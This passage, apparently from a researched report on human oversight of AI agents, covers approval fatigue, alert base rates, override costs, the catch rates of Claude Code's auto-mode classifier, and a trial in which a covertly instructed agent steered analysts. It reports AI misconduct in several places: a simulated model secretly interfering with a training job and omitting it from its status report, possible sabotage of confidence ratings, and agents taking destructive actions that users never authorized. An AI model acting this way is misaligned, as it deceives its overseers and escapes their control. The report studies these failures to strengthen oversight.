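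These experts were good at judging when to override an AI. They missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and gave up a right answer because of an AI 1.7% of the time. It helped that the question writers had deliberately included some things that are easy for people but hard for AI, and others that are the reverse, and that the players learned which AIs to trust as the games went on. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

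The players had one large weakness. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. The players took the agreement as confirmation, but it is weak evidence if the human and the AI have made the same mistake for the same reason.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Correlation neglect means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly repeat each other.

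Suppose a reviewer in the billing example has two clues about a change. A log gives odds of 3 to 1 that the change works, and the reviewer's own test gives odds of 4 to 1 that it fails. Together they give odds of 4 to 3 that it fails, so the reviewer should reject the change. Then an AI that has read only the same log recommends approval. This adds no information, but the reviewer treats it as new evidence and so counts the log twice. The odds become 9 to 4 that the change works, and the reviewer approves a change they should have rejected.

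In the model, the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Write ℓ_H for the strength of the person's evidence and ℓ_A for the strength of the AI's, both as logarithms of the odds, so that independent evidence adds up. A person who ignores the overlap decides according to whether

ℓ_H + β·ℓ_A

is positive or negative, where β is trust in the AI. Someone who understood the overlap would change these weights to allow for the repetition and would never do worse with the AI than without it. Someone who ignores it can do worse if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak enough.

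In the model, a person who is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully (β = 1) and already has 90% of its clues can do worse with the AI than without it. As the AI improves from random guessing to being right 65% of the time, the pair's accuracy falls to about 75%, because the AI's recommendation is strong enough to change decisions but adds too little new information to make up for the double counting. As the AI improves further, the pair recovers, returning to 76% when the AI alone is right about 74% of the time. The AI alone overtakes the pair once it is right about 77% of the time, so the two do best together only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 74% and 77%.

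With an overlap of 10%, this person would never do worse with the AI, and the pair would outperform either one alone until the AI's own accuracy reached about 96%. An AI that detects what the reviewer misses can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that repeats what the reviewer knows.

The damage in the 90% example is only about one percentage point. Kong and colleagues also did not find strict correlation neglect in real data. They analysed 2,199 answers to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from workers who answered alone and then saw an AI's answer. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With that little weight on the AI's evidence, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before the AI could do harm, and the estimated overlap was 7% for one AI and 13% for the other.

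In this study, distrusting the AI was a larger problem than trusting it too much. Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and GPT-4o's, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and with a stronger AI, workers would be right in even fewer disagreements.

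The one advantage of distrust in this model is that it limits double counting, by giving less weight to a weak AI that mostly repeats what the reviewer already knows. The reviewer would do better to ask what the AI had looked at.

### What average accuracy leaves out

All these comparisons weight all mistakes equally. That is reasonable when the human's answer replaces the AI's, as in fact-checking, where a wrong answer from either may do similar harm. It is less reasonable when an override only sends the work back. In the billing example, a wrong change costs $5,000 and rejecting a correct one costs $200, so the reviewer can make many bad overrides for each good one and still save money.

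But as the AI improves, overrides can start to cost more than they save. Suppose a billing reviewer rejected changes at the same rates as the car buyers, about 39% of the wrong ones and 28% of the right ones. If only 2 changes in 100 were wrong, the overrides would prevent about $3,900 of loss and cause about $5,400, before counting the reviewer's time.

Rare disasters are a more serious objection. A test on a few thousand items may contain none of the errors that an organisation fears most, so two systems with the same accuracy can carry very different risks. Routing by confidence doesn't solve this, because it misses the AI's confident errors. In the DeepMind study, about 125 of the AI's wrong verdicts were on sentences that the routing never sent to a person. Jain and colleagues also warn that a more capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings, in which case people couldn't use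 its confidence to decide which answers to check. These risks are a strong reason to have people check some of the confident answers too, especially where an error could do lasting damage, but a weaker reason to let them overrule those answers on a hunch.

People may also know things that the AI does not. Kong and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied their simulated rule to Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model. The rule, which used only the two numbers, was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the real workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Human judgment has a different kind of authority on questions about what people want, because people's preferences help determine the right answer.

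### When an override is likely to help

An organisation can find out whether its overrides help by going back over past disagreements and establishing who was right. If a missed error costs L and a wrongful rejection costs R, overrides pay when the share of them that were justified exceeds

R / (L + R)

If overriding a correct answer costs as much as accepting a wrong one, at least half of the overrides have to be right to avoid a net loss. At the billing company's prices, only 3.8% have to be right. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer who copied the car buyers' habits would miss even that threshold, because only about 2.8% of the overrides would be justified.

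That share will vary by kind of work, so the company should count each kind separately. Overrides are most likely to help where the reviewer has been more accurate than the AI on similar cases, or has relevant evidence that the AI lacked. To compare accuracy, the company needs reviewers to record their own answers before they see the AI's, at least for a sample of cases. To check for extra evidence, it can ask reviewers to name the evidence behind an override, although having to justify every override may discourage some good ones.

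Suppose a billing reviewer knows that a large customer's contract forbids partial refunds, but the agent never saw the contract. The reviewer should reject a change that allows such refunds, however confident the agent is and however good its record. If the code merely looks unfamiliar, that is little evidence that it is wrong. The reviewer could decide better after running another test or asking a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's explanation.

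## Approving agents' actions and answering alerts

A reviewer can correct a wrong answer before anyone uses it, but an agent's action may do damage immediately. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they act. The billing agent might ask to read a configuration file, install a package or delete a table. A strict verification-first norm would require the reviewer to examine every request before approving it. Each review takes only a few seconds, but there may be hundreds of requests in a day, and nearly all are harmless.

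Some companies instead use an automatic monitor that watches what the agent does and alerts a person only when an action looks dangerous. These alerts arrive less often than permission prompts, but most of them can also turn out to be about harmless actions. People pay less attention to both alerts and prompts as they accumulate. Researchers call this alert fatigue for alerts and approval fatigue for permission prompts.

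### How repetition wears down attention

One cause is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, cites research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them. A reviewer who has approved forty file reads may recognise the next prompt by its appearance and click before reading it. This saves time when prompts that look alike request similar actions, but a command that deletes customer records appears in the same box with the same two buttons.

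Harmful actions are also rare, so approval is the right answer almost every time. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful and missing one does 25 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The earlier formula for the best rejection threshold then implies that the reviewer should block an action only when the evidence is about 40 times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. If a missed action did 1,000 times as much harm, as the loss of a customer database might, fairly weak evidence would be enough. But reviewers learn from experience rather than calculating these thresholds, so they get into the habit of approving after weeks of harmless requests.

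Prompts also tend to arrive when the reviewer is busy with something else and has half forgotten what the agent was doing, because people use agents to free up their own time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they have other tasks. In its survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

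Finally, responsibility can become diffuse when several people or systems check the same action. A reviewer may approve a command because they assume the monitor would have flagged anything dangerous, while the monitor's designers assume that a person reads every command. If two reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of harmful actions, together they should catch 91%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 45%, the pair catches about 70%. The company then pays two reviewers to catch about as many harmful actions as one attentive reviewer would.

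### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the billing company's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. On average it produces 9.5 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alerts are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but it produces many false alerts because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

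These alerts are still worth having. If a missed error costs $5,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $200, as before, stopping every flagged action without review would prevent $47,500 of losses and cost about $40,000. Checking each alert would be better. At $40 a check, a reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones would leave the company about $23,000 better off than it would be without the monitor. But if the reviewer stopped looking carefully and the catch rate fell below about 22%, with the other figures unchanged, the checks would cost more than they saved. The catch rate could easily fall that far, because the reviewer would see 21 false alerts for every real one.

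A designer can reduce false alerts by letting the monitor miss slightly more of the actions it should catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives error rates for a real monitor. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead. A fast first filter errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured the false-alert rate on 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, and the miss rate on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Applying those rates to the billing company's 10,000 actions gives the following results.

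| Monitor | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | Harmless actions flagged (of 9,990) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code, first filter only | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The second stage misses one more harmful action but removes about 800 false alerts, which could be an excellent trade if people had to answer the alerts. A reviewer who caught 20% of the harmful actions among 858 alerts would stop about two, while one who caught 70% among 48 alerts would stop nearly six. The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases.

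### What hospitals know about overrides

The same arithmetic applies to security teams that monitor computer networks, because attacks make up a tiny share of the traffic. Hospitals have recorded in detail how people respond to alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or too high a dose. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

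*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. More recently, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gave a median override rate of 87% for drug-interaction alerts, and *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts.

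A doctor who overrides a useless alert is doing the job properly, so these rates don't prove alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. If only 5% of alerts were real, a perfect overseer would override the other 95%. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed therefore also asked pharmacists or physicians to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

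Two of those studies show that an override rate can be misleading. In one, intensive-care doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, the first group made about 10 inappropriate overrides and the second about 55, despite its lower override rate.

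Judgments of whether an override was appropriate are uncertain, because each study used its own criteria. In two studies of intensive care, doctors overrode roughly nine in ten drug-interaction alerts, but 82% of those overrides were judged appropriate in one study and none in the other. Inappropriate overrides still seem to matter, because the five studies (of 23) that looked at harm to patients all reported more of it after such overrides.

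Even an inappropriate override may come from ignorance or disagreement rather than fatigue. A study can show fatigue only if people respond worse as alerts accumulate. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time, so the alerts weren't necessarily the cause.

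Doctors are sometimes right to ignore an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told doctors to verify a patient's home medications, but appeared if they opened the record before the pharmacists had done their part. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, which leads clinicians to overlook the true ones. Even justified overrides can therefore produce fatigue, with doctors learning to dismiss later alerts without reading them.

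Removing bad alerts seems to help. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes a medical centre whose system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version better. If the redesign kept every significant alert, the proportion of alerts that were significant rose from 8% to about 32%.

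People can also keep paying attention to a specific alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied a warning about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Doctors accepted it 1,479 times out of 2,361, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted it about 96% of the time when the patient had not taken such a drug before, but 40% of the time when the patient had. Doctors mostly overrode the alert for a plausible reason, that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which looks much more like judgment than fatigue.

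### What people do with permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked every user for permission before it ran commands or modified files. In March 2026, Anthropic said users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues that many users are clicking by reflex.

The hospital evidence is a reason for caution in interpreting approval rates. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions, so a 97% approval rate could mean people reject too many. An approval rate also can't show whether the rejected actions were the harmful ones.

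Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users approve nearly every command, but when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, the same users reject it 39% of the time. General deference to the AI evidently doesn't explain why they approve so many commands. However, there is also more to disagree with in a plan. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

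Plans are also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that agents present plans and file edits with the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

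But reviewing plans can't replace reviewing commands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command. The billing agent might sensibly propose deleting twelve test accounts, then write a command that leaves out the filter and deletes every account.

Many users respond to the prompts by switching them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had given the user too little information. A company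 that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less human review than one that requires it for only a few.

Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, argue that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a user who approves the same kind of request twenty times may be tired of answering it. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just a single command. Otherwise an agent can respond to a refusal by trying another command with the same effect.

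Developers who review code carefully also approve some actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, but the difference was not significant. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in it.

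Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report taking more care either. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. The survey relied on self-reports, and more candid developers may have been more willing to report both knowing of problems and skipping close review.

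Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve an agent's actions without scrutiny when those actions involved destructive commands, access to sensitive data or changes to live systems. A diff gives the reviewer something specific to check, but developers who read diffs may simply be more careful.

### Anthropic's experiment with planted commands

Testing whether people catch dangerous actions requires knowing which actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

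The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

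Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even when they were fresh. Some may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command. Many probably saw no reason to care, since they were working on someone else's code in an environment where nothing could be lost. They might catch a good deal more on their own projects, with real customers' data, but they would have to catch several times as many to match the classifier.

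The experiment also favoured the classifier because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's harmful actions often look like reasonable steps that the user never authorized. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases from March. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the prompt should have an advantage in these cases, because they know what they meant and the classifier has to infer it.

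The result also covers only catch rates, and a full comparison would need the rates at which testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands. In March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which suggests that it didn't achieve its catch rate by constantly blocking actions.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, but it still missed 7% of the attacks overall.

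### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

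Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real users and real consequences, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where it is easier to do serious harm.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would then make up about 6 in 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in 10,000 auto mode sessions, and the ranking would reverse. The true flagging rates may be very different, but without them we can't tell which mode is safer per session.

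Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, and it published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default on several plans. Even so, it recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That recommendation is consistent with the 13.6% result, because an engineer who checks three commands before a release is doing a different job from a tester who clicks through fifty. The experiment gives a strong reason to doubt routine approval by people who have little at stake, but it doesn't measure what a careful expert can catch.

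### When the dangerous actions are common

People do much better in an independent experiment with different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

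People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorized ones and let 94.1% of the necessary ones through. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, the day included only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were unauthorized, so participants had good reason to stay alert. At the same rates, with 10 harmful actions among 10,000, they would have caught 6 and wrongly blocked about 590 harmless ones. In practice, people who saw that many harmless requests would probably start approving every request.

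Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. When people had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. They blocked about 68% of the other unauthorized actions.

For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unauthorized ones. So 70% of the prompts were for unauthorized actions, a far higher share than for any monitor in the table above. But this group still approved 46% of the unauthorized actions, slightly more than the people who saw every request. Reducing the number of prompts didn't help by itself, perhaps because even the full 18 were too few to tire anyone. The prompts described the actions neutrally, and people who didn't mind an action had no reason to block it.

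The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They blocked only about 40% of the unauthorized actions, and personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected already. But Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, and people saw a prompt only where their own rule called for one, so the reason for their leniency is unclear.

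### Checking the record of what an agent did

Overseers can also check an agent's work after it has finished, when no prompts interrupt them. They read a trace, a record of the agent's steps that often includes screenshots and summaries. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web.

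In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, to list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

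Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several focused on the final answer. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. This is another case of someone relying on an AI despite being skeptical of it, even with the evidence on the screen.

The second study tried three shorter formats on tasks that the agent had already finished. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some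 of the difference in results.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still read the wrong figure or the wrong page, and a format that emphasizes the sequence draws attention away from such details.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the evidence for it. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, too small a change to mean much with 12 people. The averages they report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

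People who found an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident that the wrong answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have mistaken this for an improvement. The researchers suspect that the misplaced confidence came from the green check marks beside each requirement, which appeared whenever the agent had recorded the requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

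### Designing for the person who checks

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) looks at similar weaknesses and argues that developers should support the overseer. It appeared in the same month as Anthropic's experiment and doesn't discuss it, but it can be read as a reply to anyone who takes the evidence above as a reason to remove people from the approval process. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose skill and awareness, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. They add that developers then ask those same people to be vigilant without giving them the means.

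The paper also describes how the damage could spread. Companies may use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

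Their remedies start with asking people for approval less often. An organisation can set limits within which the agent may act freely, let software check whatever needs no judgment, and group related changes so that a person reviews them together. For the decisions that remain, the tool should slow people down, for example by having them record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them.

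Some of these ideas address the causes described above. Grouping changes together reduces interruptions, but it works only for actions the company can undo. Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits from the agent's output makes it clearer whose job it is to say no and removes an incentive to approve.

Breaks alone look less promising. On Anthropic's figures, a break that fully restored a tester's attention would raise the catch rate from about 5% to about 17%. Slowing people down also uses up their time and goodwill. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like systems less when they reduce over-reliance, and a user who dislikes the prompts can often turn them off.

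Most of the proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested with AI agents. Yan's rules and Microsoft's specification were sensible designs meant to help the overseer, but neither improved the catch rate. Hospitals have tried grading alerts and requiring doctors to justify overriding the severe ones, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems* describes these remedies as feasible only in single-site studies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that a test of oversight should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery, because having an approval button doesn't show that oversight works.

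The two positions are largely compatible. Mitchell and colleagues want software to handle checks that need no judgment, and Anthropic wants people to review high-stakes changes. The billing company could let a classifier decide about file reads and test runs, and reserve its prompts for irreversible actions. Before the agent deletes anything, the prompt could show how many customer accounts the command would remove, next to the number of test accounts in the original request. A reviewer would not need special vigilance to notice that the command would remove 40,000 accounts instead of twelve.

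## Reading an AI's explanation of its work

When the billing agent finishes a fix, it also gives the reviewer a few paragraphs explaining what went wrong and why the change works. It may include test results, links to log entries and pages of working notes as well. A reviewer has to check these parts in different ways and can learn different things from them, though people tend to call all of it the AI's explanation.

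### Justifications, evidence and reasoning

A justification is an argument written for the reader. The agent might write that the program charged some customers twice because two processes handled the same payment, and that its change makes the second process wait. To check this, the reviewer has to find out whether both processes did handle the same payment and whether the change makes the second one wait. That usually means reading the code, so the reviewer learns from a justification where to look but still has to do most of the checking.

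Cited evidence is material that exists apart from the argument, such as a log entry, a test result or a court decision. The reviewer can often quickly check whether it is genuine and supports the claim, but this doesn't reveal what the agent left out. An authentic log extract might contain only the payments that went through correctly, and the reviewer would have to search the full log to find the ones that didn't.

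A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the text it produces while it works towards an answer. It may contain doubts, abandoned ideas and plans that never reach the final report. A reviewer can compare it with the record of what the agent did. If the agent wrote that it had tested refunds and the record contains no such test, either the reasoning or the record is wrong. Even if the two agree, the reviewer can't rule out that something the model never wrote down influenced the answer, because they can't compare the text with the computation inside the model. Some products show users only a summary of the reasoning, which a reviewer should treat as one more justification.

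An AI's reasoning can contradict the justification it gives. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model planned in its reasoning to interfere quietly with a training job, did so, and left it out of its status report.

### Why a good argument is weak evidence

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one. Suppose 2% of the billing agent's changes are wrong, and it writes a convincing justification for 95% of its correct changes and 90% of its wrong ones. A reviewer who reads a convincing justification should lower the estimated chance of an error from 2% to 1.9%. If 98% of the correct changes and 30% of the wrong ones pass a test, a pass lowers the chance of an error from 2% to 0.6%.

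A reviewer who finds the AI's justification as reassuring as the test will accept more changes, both correct and faulty, without getting better at telling them apart. An unconvincing justification is more informative than a convincing one. With the same figures, it should raise the estimated chance of an error to 3.9%.

Blanchard and colleagues report that a language model's explanations alone can increase people's reliance on its correct and incorrect responses alike. In one experiment they review, by Kim and colleagues, people rated answers with explanations more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions about them, but also relied more on the wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. People's satisfaction is also a poor guide to the accuracy of their decisions. In another of the reviewed experiments,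 people choosing a car found search with a language model more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Older research on explainable AI is less consistent. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, an explanation that raised people's confidence in one system made them doubt their conclusions in another. Some studies found that showing evidence against a recommendation made people consider it for longer, while others found that it only added to their mental workload. The survey attributes many of these contradictions to differences in the tasks and the people. For example, experts in a field rely less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data.

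Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. This would partly explain why people went on accepting wrong answers after the AI had explained them, which researchers had often blamed on cognitive bias or misplaced trust. To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy, but people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggested route much easier to check. They also accepted fewer when more money depended on being right.

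A route drawn through a maze is more like cited evidence than a justification, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Few explanations of code or legal arguments are that easy to check. The maze results therefore support explanations that make checking faster, but give little reason to expect much from longer or more eloquent ones.

The account also applies to the billing reviewer who bore only a fifth of the loss from an error and so skipped a $40 check that was worth $14 to them. If the agent linked each claim to the log entry behind it, and this cut the cost of the check to $10, the reviewer would check without anyone insisting.

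Source citations seem to work this way with language models. Blanchard and colleagues found that citations and noticeable inconsistencies in a response were both associated with less reliance on incorrect responses. They explain that sources make responses easier to verify. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind also did better with quotations than with the AI's verdict. But easy access to evidence doesn't guarantee that people find more errors. In the Microsoft study, it apparently only helped them find errors faster.

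Justifications could become more useful if their tone reflected how likely the model was to be right. Blanchard and colleagues cite work that aligned a language model's explanations with its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. A reviewer could then treat hesitant wording as a reason to check. Unlike a general warning, it would appear only on some answers, but it would not flag errors the model was confident about.

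### When both answers are defensible

All of these checks assume that there is a right answer, but much professional work consists of choices on which competent people could reasonably differ. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026 by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, is a trial of how people make such choices with an agent. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a program or treatment has caused. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, evaluating an advisory program run by a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend that the cooperative expand the program or end it.

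In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) lists the choices they faced, each between two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. They could compare farms' results directly, adjusting for differences between the farms, or compare how the results had changed over time. They could assess every member farm or only those enrolled in the program, and they could weight farms equally or by production.

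For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received hidden instructions to argue for it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German-language account of the trial, the agent also had to be honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

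The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers estimated four preregistered effects, though they registered the plan after the first 17 participants had started.

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
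| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference. The 72 points are the gap between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

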